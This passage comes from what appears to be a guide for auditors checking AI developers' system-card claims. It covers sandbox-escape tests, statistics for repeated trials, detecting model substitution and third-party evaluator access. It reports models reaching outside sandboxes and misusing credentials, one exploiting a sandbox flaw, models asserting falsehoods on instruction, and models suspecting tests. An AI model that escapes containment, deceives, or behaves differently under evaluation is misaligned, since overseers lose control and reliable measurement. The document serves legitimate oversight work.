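The similar test is Siren, which O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) described on an Anthropic blog two weeks after the release, in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. A model gets a routine task in a sandbox with a known hole, and something outside would help it finish. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) explains that Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios, built from 26 sandboxes, and takes three separate measurements: whether the model looked or tried to reach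 outside, whether it used the bait, and whether it did so in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows.

A model's results can look very different depending on what is measured. Mythos 5.2 and three other recent models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8%, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, well below the 39% reported earlier. The earlier figures probably count any use of the bait, but the two sets of scenarios differ in size, so an auditor should ask Anthropic to confirm how the tests are related. Until then, "the model escaped in 3% of cases" is a bad paraphrase, because a model can leave a sandbox without touching anything outside it.

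The result supports the conclusion that Mythos 5.2 used outside material far less often than Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's test. Mythos 5.2 did so in about 56 of 1,800 scenarios and Mythos 5 in about 700, a gap far too wide to be luck. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios, which could be luck. If every scenario were independent, Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.8 percentage points. The real margin is probably wider because many scenarios in Siren share a few sandbox designs.

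The figure does not estimate how often Mythos 5.2 would do this for customers, most of whom don't set tasks that require a break-out. Anthropic gives the same warning about Siren's rates. Attempts to get out fell by 68% to 96% when the model's instructions included a description of the sandbox and six added rules, so a well-configured product may do better than the test, though an unusual one could do worse. The problem also occurs outside purpose-built traps. Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment, an incident the company rated as low severity.

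A low rate also does not mean that the model is unable to escape. Siren uses holes that are easy to find because it is meant to measure whether a model would go through one. A test of ability would use holes that are hard to find.

The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. Anthropic credits part of it to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but says in the Siren post that this doesn't fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2. The model may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested, and cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card contains almost no estimate of that effect.

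An auditor with only public material might therefore write: "Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The audit did not repeat the test or establish a rate for ordinary use." The auditor would need the logs, or a sample of scenarios to rerun, to use a stronger word than "reported".

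### How many claims an outsider can check

The sandbox result is better documented than most. In *From Claim to Check*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and used a six-field reproducibility rubric to score whether an outsider could validate each one using only what the company had released with it. Just 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable.

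Ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how the company ran the test, and no access to the context of the evaluation caused most of the failures. A company can fix ambiguous wording with one email, and can complete a test description if someone kept notes. Lack of access is harder to fix, because the auditor may need the test questions, the scoring program or the exact version of the model that was tested.

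The study is a proof of concept with a small sample. Even if the 61 claims were selected at random, the true share could be between about one in ten and one in three. A claim that fails the rubric may still be true. But an auditor who plans to verify a whole card from public material should expect most findings to be "not established".

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined the context that evaluation reports give for their results. It scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, including developers' own cards and papers and reports by outside groups such as METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute. Each report got 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine points, and the average was 0.86. Reports usually described what the evaluators had tested and how, but often left out what a reader would need to judge the evaluators.

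| Information | Reports that gave any |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 of 20 |
| Evaluators' access to the model, computing power or time | 7 of 20 |
| Peer review or quality check before publication | 4 of 20 |
| Evaluators' background | 3 of 20 |
| How the evaluators were chosen, conflicts of interest, contracts | 3 of 20 |
| What change to the model would make the results out of date | 0 of 20 |

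Outside groups' reports did not clearly score higher than developers' own. METR's report on OpenAI's o1 model averaged 0.78, while OpenAI's o1 card averaged 0.89. Scores also varied within companies, with four Google documents scoring between 0.56 and 1.44. The scores measure only how much a report discloses, so a team that disclosed it had no review and explained why would get full marks on that point.

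Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators fill in an "audit card" covering six subjects: who they are, what they evaluated, how, with what access and resources, under what financial and contractual arrangements, and who reviewed the work. A developer could include the same details in the system card instead of a separate document. Staufer and colleagues concede that small evaluators may not have time to fill in the card, and that a completed card can still contain false information. An auditor can use the card as a list of things to request.

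The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, assesses whole companies instead of single claims. It uses 100 indicators covering topics such as training data, computing power, risks and use. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers made the indicators more demanding and added companies between the two editions, so the drop overstates how much disclosure declined. The index measures openness, not safety. IBM's models were well behind the frontier, and it probably had fewer secrets to protect than the companies that scored lower.

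### Late, missing and revised cards

A card's publication date can also be evidence. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it "experimental", and published the first model card 22 days later, on 16 April. That card was six pages long, and Google issued a fuller one at the end of the month. In 2023 the company had promised the White House that it would publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all significant new public releases within the commitment's scope.

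Google told TechCrunch in early April that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was honouring them.

Dated copies of the product page and the card would prove that the public could use the model for three weeks before Google published a report on it. It is less certain that this broke the White House pledge, because the pledge set no deadline. An auditor could reasonably infer one, since a safety report is most useful to people deciding whether to use a new model, but would have to disclose that the deadline was an interpretation. Calling the model "experimental" is a weaker defence, because the pledge covered public releases and Google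 had put the model in a consumer app and advertised it as its most intelligent.

The delay could not prove that the model was dangerous or that Google had skipped the tests, since a company in a hurry may publish good results late as easily as bad ones. The card that eventually appeared can't show that Google finished the tests before release unless it gives their dates, because staff could have run some of them after 25 March. Only dated logs or an outside tester's records would show what Google knew on the day of release.

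Under Illinois and California law, the report is now due before or at the same time as deployment, and the Illinois act has no exception for experimental products. A developer might still argue that it released the model mainly for research or evaluation, which does not count as deployment. The auditor would then look at who could get the model, whether they paid, and how the developer advertised it. If the developer published no card, the same facts determine whether it was required to publish one.

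Companies also change cards after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April 2026. Its changelog, dated the next day, records that Anthropic removed a quotation attributed to the new model because an older one, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced it. Anthropic also corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report. When a card summarises an outside group's work, the auditor should read the group's own report.

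Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, but its changelog, dated 11 June, records a substantive change. Along with small corrections, such as the effort level behind a benchmark score, Anthropic replaced its description of the safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models. The new text describes a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model. Anyone checking what the company told customers on release day needs the original version, and the cover date can't be used to tell the two versions apart.

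A changelog counts in a developer's favour because readers don't have to find the changes themselves. But it includes only the changes the developer chose to list, so the auditor should still compare saved copies of the card.

### What developers leave out, and what to ask for instead

Some omissions are justified. A full account of a biological weapons test could teach someone how to build a weapon. Details of an architecture or a training method are trade secrets. A description of how the company monitors its models could help an attacker, or perhaps a future model, avoid the monitoring. Published test questions can end up in the next model's training data, which spoils the test.

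Anthropic faced this problem when it explained why Mythos Preview was so much better than its predecessors. The company wrote that human researchers, not AI, had made the advances behind the improvement. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Anthropic calls its interviews with those researchers its most direct evidence, and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". Anthropic gave more detail to external reviewers. An auditor can't base a finding on interviews nobody outside the company has seen, but can ask those reviewers what they saw and whether it persuaded them.

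| Reason for the omission | Typical missing item | What the auditor can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Questions and answers from a biology test | A reading on company premises by a qualified expert, who signs a statement about the test's difficulty and scoring |
| Trade secrets | Training method, architecture, private benchmarks | A confidential briefing, or the same benchmark run by an outside evaluator |
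| Security | How monitoring works | A trial in which the auditor plants bad behaviour and counts how much the monitors catch |
| Protecting the test | Full set of scenarios | A random sample, chosen by the auditor, with the model's complete responses |

Auditors without inside access can still ask a developer to publish the hash of a withheld document, so that a regulator can check the document later, and to explain its redactions. Illinois permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a separate document from August, already has a section on the scope of its redactions.

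A developer can disclose which version was tested, how many times it ran a test, whether the safeguards were on and who paid the evaluators without giving a bioterrorist anything useful. When a developer cites security for leaving out facts like these, the auditor should ask what harm the disclosure would cause and record the answer next to the claim.

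## The behaviour of the deployed model

An auditor can use the product to find out some of what a system card omits. A well-recorded test of the live product is direct and original evidence, so it ranks above most documents that a developer supplies. It also examines the system that affects users. Cen and Alur compared access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model's design and the finished model. They concluded that auditing the finished model leaves the least ambiguity, because good data and a sound procedure can still produce a harmful system.

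Tests of a deployed model are best at proving that something can happen. If a developer says its chatbot never recommends a certain drug to children, one properly recorded recommendation refutes the claim. Showing that the chatbot rarely makes this recommendation takes thousands of answers, and no number of tests can show that it never will.

### What to record

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
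| The full prompt, with earlier messages and uploaded files | An earlier message may have asked for the strange answer |
| The full output, with refusals, warnings and errors | An extract can leave out the caveat |
| Date and time | The developer may change the product the next day |
| Model identifier and route: app, website or API | Each route can add its own instructions and filters |
| Settings, such as temperature, reasoning effort, tools and memory | They can change the answer |
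| Account type, country and language | Customers may get different models or safeguards |
| Every run, numbered, including the uneventful ones | Readers need to know how many attempts a failure took |

An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model. It usually gives a better record than the app, because the auditor can save the exact data sent and received, and hash the files the same day. But if the audit concerns what ordinary users experience, the auditor has to test the app too.

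Repeated runs are necessary because the same prompt can produce different answers. Some of this variation is deliberate, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word. Answers can vary even at the lowest temperature. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a model's calculations shift slightly depending on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing.

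A single screenshot fails as evidence for several reasons. Anyone can edit the text of a web page before taking the picture. Even a genuine screenshot rarely shows the earlier conversation, the custom instructions or the model version. It also doesn't show how many times the person tried. If a model fails once in 1,000 tries, someone who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one alarming screenshot. An auditor who sees one on social media can treat it as a lead and run the same prompt, say, 200 times.

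The auditor should write the protocol before running anything. It lists the prompts, the settings, the number of runs, what counts as a failure, and how to score refusals, time-outs and borderline answers. It also sets a rule for when to stop, because an auditor who keeps testing until the result looks bad, or stops as soon as it looks good, will get a biased failure rate. Hashing and timestamping the protocol lets readers check that nobody changed it later. A pilot run can reveal badly worded prompts, but its results shouldn't count towards the final rate.

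### What a clean result proves

If an auditor runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

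If customers use the product 10 million times, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures. The test gives no reason to think there are that many, but it can't rule them out.

Auditors need more trials to test for rarer behaviour. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported unwanted actions that occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. To support a limit that low, an auditor would need about 30,000 trials with no unwanted actions, on tasks similar to those Anthropic monitored. Help Net Security gives the price of Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. At that price, 30,000 short questions, with 500 input and 500 output tokens each, would cost $720. Scoring the answers reliably would cost much more, as would testing the model on long tasks.

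The formula assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the kind of use the finding is about. Thirty prompts run 100 times each make 3,000 runs, but if each prompt almost always fails or almost never does, the auditor has learned about only 30 cases, and the limit is closer to 3/30, or 10%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that the failures of three small models on school maths problems followed systematic patterns and were not spread evenly. Its method therefore samples more heavily where failures are common, which finds them with far fewer runs. An auditor can search the same way, but the report should distinguish the raw failure rate on prompts chosen to cause failures from the rate among customers.

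The definition of failure can matter as much as the sample size. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 outputs per model from 90 prompts and scored them under three definitions. The narrowest counted only harmful answers, the next added failures to refuse, and the broadest added gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. An auditor who chose the definition after seeing these results could make either model look worse.

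### Checking a published rate

Anthropic's sandbox test gave a failure rate of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 scenarios and counts 50 failures, a rate of 5.0%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.8% to 6.5%, which excludes 3.1%. If the true rate were 3.1%, the auditor would expect 31 failures and would count at least 50 in fewer than one audit in a thousand.

This overstates the evidence, because the published figure is also an estimate, based on about 1,800 scenarios. The two samples differ by 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from about 0.3 to 3.5. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would arise about 1% of the time, so the results still conflict, but less strongly.

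Repeated scenarios weaken the evidence further. Suppose the 1,000 trials were 100 scenarios run ten times each, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario. The effective sample size would be 1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 270 independent trials. The interval would widen to 2.4%–7.6%, which includes 3.1%.

Even a clear statistical difference doesn't show that the company published a false number. For a fair comparison, the auditor has to match Anthropic's model version, safeguards, test conditions and definition of failure, and use the same scenarios or a random sample of them.

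An outside auditor will struggle to match the version and the scenarios. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2, so the auditor would probably be testing Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model but stricter filters. The auditor would also have to write new scenarios, and slightly easier escapes in those could explain the whole gap between the audit's result and Anthropic's. The auditor should then report that the product failed in 5.0% of the audit's own scenarios, and that the audit did not reproduce Anthropic's test. That result is still a good reason to ask for the original scenarios.

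### When users get a different system

A company can change the instructions, filters and routing around a model without changing the model itself.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before the user's message. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Grok on the social network X received altered system prompts on three occasions in 2025. xAI blamed the changes on rogue employees or a bad update. An auditor who tested Grok only through the API would probably have missed all three. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to assert things it knew to be false, so two products built on that model could differ in how truthful they are.

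Because of routing, the model that answers a request may not be the one the auditor selected. Help Net Security reported that when Fable 5.2's filters block a request, Anthropic returns an answer from Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. An auditor who sent Fable 5.2 a hundred biology questions might record many answers from Opus 5. The auditor should note any sign of a switch and score those answers separately.

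Some safeguards may operate without any sign to the user. One possible example is Fable 5's safeguards against developing frontier models, which Anthropic described differently in the first version of the card. According to a Hacker News commenter who quoted that version, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards limited Claude's effectiveness and "will not be visible to the user". The quotation needs to be checked against a saved copy of the original card before it counts as evidence. If the quotation is accurate, an auditor who tested Fable 5 on such work in its first days could have mistaken a deliberate limit for a lack of ability.

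Faults can also change the product. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An auditor who sent ten requests then would have had about a 17% probability of missing the problem, and one who did get a bad answer could easily have attributed it to chance.

Auditors can limit these problems by testing through the route most users take, spreading the runs over several days, and repeating a small fixed set of prompts throughout the audit. If the answers to those prompts change, auditors should report the results from before and after the change separately.

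### Checking which model is answering

Researchers have developed statistical tests of whether two endpoints serve the same model. An endpoint is an address to which software sends requests for a named model. The early work concerned companies that host open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the endpoint under test, and compared the answers character by character or token by token. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble the other source's answers, and the gap is larger than chance alone would produce, the two sources probably differ.

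The test had a median power of 77.4% with an average of ten answers per prompt, so it typically caught a real difference about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models. These results did not prove fraud, since a host might have compressed the model to save money or set it up wrongly.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that takes one answer per prompt from the endpoint and ranks it among many answers from a local copy of the model. If the models match, the ranks should be evenly spread. Because the test sends each prompt only once, it suits an auditor who worries that the host might recognise repeated prompts. *DiFR* (2025) points out that this test compares overall patterns of answers. To check individual outputs instead, the auditor needs the host to use a random seed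 the auditor knows. The seed is the number that determines the model's random choices.

Hosts can also swap the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this case. Honest hosts differ in temperature and other settings, so a test has to tolerate those differences. After the company adjusted both older tests to do so, neither could detect a host that swapped the model for 10% of 200 short requests. The company's method measures how surprising each answer would be from the claimed model, corrects for shifts that affect the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. The company fixed the thresholds before scoring any answers from real endpoints.

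At the same 10% rate, the new method detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It flagged no honest endpoint in more than 6.9% of audits. But it failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by the developer's own platform. An auditor of a frontier developer would want to catch a similar swap. The company adapted the competing tests itself, so an independent comparison would be useful.

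### Closed weights

The rank test and *API-TAIL* both need a copy of the claimed model's weights, and the leading American developers don't publish the weights of their best models. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests resellers without the weights by using the developer's official API as the reference. Its questions cover obscure facts at the edge of the model's knowledge, where the model often repeats the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models give different answers. The test first measures how often the official API's answers to the same questions differ from each other, then checks whether the reseller's answers differ from the official ones significantly more often.

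In trials with 16 endpoints, the test detected all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of an endpoint with itself. It flagged seven of 28 real reseller endpoints. Auditing an endpoint that claimed to serve GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the reference answers were ready. Fang and colleagues stress that the test identifies the service, not the weights, and that a result of "same" means only that it found too few disagreements to report a difference.

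When the developer's own service is under audit, an auditor can compare it only with its own past, because there is no more authoritative endpoint. One way is to track log probabilities, which some APIs return to show the probability the model assigned to each word. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and tracked the log probabilities. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, but none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes; two didn't reply and two said they could not share details. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned log probabilities.

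The 2026 method needs only text. At the lowest temperature, most prompts give the same first word every time, but for a few prompts the model is almost evenly split between two words. A tiny change to the model makes one of those words stop appearing. Using such prompts, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests to a different model. The researchers had chosen cheap endpoints, so the share is weak evidence about the leading developers' flagship products. At those prices, hourly checks would cost an average of about $0.52 per endpoint per year, so cost is not a good reason to forgo monitoring.

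| Question | What the auditor can compare with | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does a host serve the open model it names? | The published weights | The host's service departs from those weights |
| Does a reseller serve the closed model it names? | The developer's official API | The two services behave differently |
| Has the developer changed its own closed model? | The auditor's earlier samples | Something changed after those samples |
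| Did the developer release the copy that outsiders tested? | Outputs the testers saved, if they saved any | The tested and released systems differ, for whatever reason |

Drift tests don't reveal why a model's behaviour changed. A new model, a compressed version of the old one and a change of hardware can all look alike, and a hardware change may leave the developer with nothing to disclose. If a test detects drift, the auditor should rerun the main tests and ask what changed. A test that finds no drift doesn't prove that the model is unchanged, because a developer could recognise the monitoring prompts and answer them with the old model.

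The last row applies to cases like Mythos 5.2, where METR tested an early version. If testers keep the outputs from a fixed set of harmless prompts, someone can later run the same prompts on the product. A clear difference would show that customers have a different system from the one tested, even if the developer hasn't disclosed a change.

### What querying from outside can't show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the original case against relying on queries alone. There are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss problems such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. They also can't study the model separately from its filters, so a run of safe answers might come from a safe model or from a good filter in front of a dangerous one. The difference matters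 if the developer offers some customers the same model with fewer filters.

Auditors' choice of prompts can also mislead them. A developer who knows the test can train the model to pass those cases and leave the underlying fault in place. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because its explanations tend not to match how it reached them, as Casper and colleagues found. Auditors with access to the weights can search for failures more efficiently and retrain the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally display. Access to documents and staff lets them trace a problem back to a decision.

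Auditors can now detect many changes to a service cheaply without the provider's help, which has strengthened the case for outside testing since 2024. But some recent models' suspicion of tests has weakened it. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An outside auditor can make test prompts look like ordinary requests, but can't look inside the model to check whether it recognised the test.

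For some criteria, the extra access would add little. If a company promises that its app will show a crisis helpline to anyone who mentions suicide, the auditor needs only the app and a good sample of messages. If it promises that a model has no hidden ability to help make a weapon, queries can reveal such an ability but never prove that it is absent. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, with occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of fast-changing things such as API behaviour. Outsiders could do much of the monitoring, but the deep reviews need the company's cooperation.

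### Terms of service and legal protection

Testing a product from outside usually requires agreeing to the developer's terms of service, which may forbid things a safety test needs to do, such as trying to get round a safeguard. According to a passage quoted on Hacker News, Anthropic's terms prohibit using Claude to develop competing models. An auditor testing whether Claude would help with that could appear to be breaking this rule.

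Monitoring makes a clash between auditor and developer more likely. The safeguards on Fable 5.2 track usage across many requests to find patterns of misuse, and thousands of harmful-looking prompts from one account form such a pattern. The developer might close the account during the audit or argue that the auditor broke a contract. Companies have legitimate reasons to enforce their usage rules, because an auditor and an attacker can look the same to them. But a developer could also use the rules to stop a test that was going badly.

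Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments and developers create "targeted safe harbors" to protect people who test or audit AI systems in good faith. The protection would depend on following established best practices, and it should not create a "liability gap" in which nobody is responsible for harm that the research causes. Deciding who qualifies is the hard part, because developers who approve the researchers themselves can leave out their critics, while a protection that anyone can claim would also be available to criminals who get caught. A rule based on conduct, such as keeping dangerous outputs private and reporting serious flaws to the developer first, would avoid both problems better than a list of approved people.

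Without such protection, an auditor should save a copy of the terms that apply on the first day of testing, get legal advice on any test they seem to forbid, and ask the developer for written permission. Asking could reveal which account belongs to the auditor, and the developer could then treat that account differently. To check for this, the auditor can ask for permission that covers several ordinary accounts without naming them, then compare their results with those from the known account. If the developer refuses and the auditor drops the test, the report should name the test and quote the term that ruled it out.

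## Cooperation with outside evaluators

Evaluators who work with a developer's permission can do things customers can't, such as testing a model before release, switching off its filters or reading its reasoning. An auditor can use their test results as evidence about the model, and the developer's treatment of the evaluators as evidence about the developer.

A developer that cooperates more with outside evaluators may get worse results. One developer might give evaluators a month with the final model, let them publish everything, and learn that its safeguards are weak. Another might allow three days with an early version and get a clean report. Saying that the second developer "passed outside testing" would make it look better than the first, although it cooperated less and its report reveals little about the model.

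### Recording how the developer behaved

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Which versions did the evaluators get? | Identifiers in the evaluators' own logs, compared with the release record |
| When did they get access, and for how many working days? | The dates when the developer opened and closed their accounts |
| How deep was the access? | The contract, and a list of requests that the developer refused |
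| Who paid? | Fees, free use of the model, and any other business between the two |
| Who could edit or block publication? | The publication clause, and drafts from before and after the developer's review |
| What changed after the findings? | Retests, release notes, and the company's decision on each recommendation |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, has published some of this information about its work for OpenAI, following AEF-1, a voluntary standard that asks evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, and that SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment to fit. SecureBio then got four days. According to the disclosure, the standard says evaluators often need at least 20 business days.

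Whatever the tests found, an auditor can cite this as first-hand evidence that OpenAI allowed less time than it had agreed to, but it doesn't show why. Short deadlines are common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice that they can test a model before its release. OpenAI has given evaluators more time on other occasions. For example, it let METR and Redwood extend their on-site investigation of the Hugging Face break-in from two days to six.

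The last row of the table is usually the hardest to fill in. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a good example involving gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. OpenAI had retrained the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and asked outsiders to review the method. It then published a list of which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, which an auditor can check item by item.

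### Three levels of access

"The evaluators had access to the model" can refer to many different levels of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, each including the one before it. These levels measure access for testing a model, whereas the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues measure confidence in a whole audit.

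| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, read its reasoning, turn filters on or off, try copies from different stages of training and one without safety training | System prompt, topics excluded from the training data, statements about internal test results, how well safeguards perform | At least 20 business days |
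| AL2 | Retrain it on their own data, change how it picks words, see log probabilities and the filters' responses | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used in the product | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal state, and study the filters separately | Full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues match the levels to the code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried the kind of model access AL3 describes on a closed model, and of no company that had allowed evaluators more than 20 business days. They relied on public information, so actual practice may differ. Other readers of the code could also match the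 levels to its terms differently.

An auditor should record the three columns separately, because a developer can provide a lot in one and little in another. SecureBio had four days, which falls short of AL1 however deep its access was. More of one kind of access also doesn't make up for a lack of another. For instance, a backdoor is very hard to find by querying a model, even for someone who has its complete training data. The labels can also mislead. The information provided at AL1 is labelled "minimal", but it includes the design of the safety filters and figures on their performance, which the same paper elsewhere classes as "substantial".

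None of these levels covers how a company uses AI internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators need access like an employee's to study this, including interviews with staff and incident logs. In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is good evidence about that part of the system and about Anthropic's willingness to let METR attack it.

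### What companies and evaluators want

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, has described how its members use outsiders. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three purposes:

- **Confirmation:** outsiders check the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods, or tracing the argument from the results to the decision about release.
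- **Robustness:** outsiders test the model with methods of their own, which can include attacks on its safeguards.
- **Supplementation:** outsiders add expertise or extra hands that the developer lacks.

An auditor needs to know which kind of outside assessment took place. The Forum notes that supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims, so a company can truthfully mention "outside experts" in a system card when those experts only helped it write its own biology test. A review of methods also wouldn't catch mistakes made in running a well-designed test.

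The Forum's report leaves the important choices to the developer, which engages outsiders "where appropriate" and at the times and depths it expects to be most useful. A developer could follow the report and still test very little. The report describes approaches that members have used or considered, so it isn't evidence that any particular member has used any of them.

Evaluators would like more time and an earlier start. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that public release is no longer the important barrier for harm. Some evaluators want to test models during training instead. Companies have to plan around release dates, and they worry about leaks. They also make requests about testing methods. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks anyone measuring its models' abilities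 to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own coding tool, because a cruder setup can make a model look less capable than it is. The request is sensible, but an auditor should still note which parts of a test the developer influenced.

The sharpest disagreement is over publication. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluators' own work and the terms of the contract. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit the grounds on which it can withhold approval. One excerpt does let researchers publish what they learn from the publicly available version of a model. OpenAI has since signed new agreements, so an auditor would need the current contract.

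Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that the developer be allowed to redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and that the evaluators say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Anthropic's terms with METR are close to this. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards remains wary, and told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". If a company can block reports, the absence of unfavorable published reports is weak evidence that none were written.

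### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators are small organisations that depend on the companies for access and sometimes for money. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told NPR in September 2026 that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. The work can also be expensive. One evaluator told Axios that responsibly testing whether a model could exploit unpublished software flaws would require buying information about the flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

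OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result. METR accepts free computing but no other payment from AI companies, and it has disclosed that this support and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Accenture has evaluators inside Anthropic and a separate business relationship with the company to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms. When NPR asked about the potential conflict of interest, Accenture pointed to press releases that didn't address it.

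Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn of conflicts of interest like that of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. They also describe less obvious ties, such as evaluators' staff still holding shares in a former employer or hoping for a job at the company they are testing. In October 2026, CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that nobody had settled how to fund the outside evaluators that companies had promised to bring in. Brundage has suggested a common industry fund, or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors.

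Companies also pay their financial auditors, so payment alone isn't a reason to reject a report, though it does affect how much weight favourable findings deserve. An unfavourable finding from an evaluator who depends on the company deserves at least as much weight as one from an independent evaluator, because the dependent evaluator could lose the next contract by publishing it.

### Whether companies act on the findings

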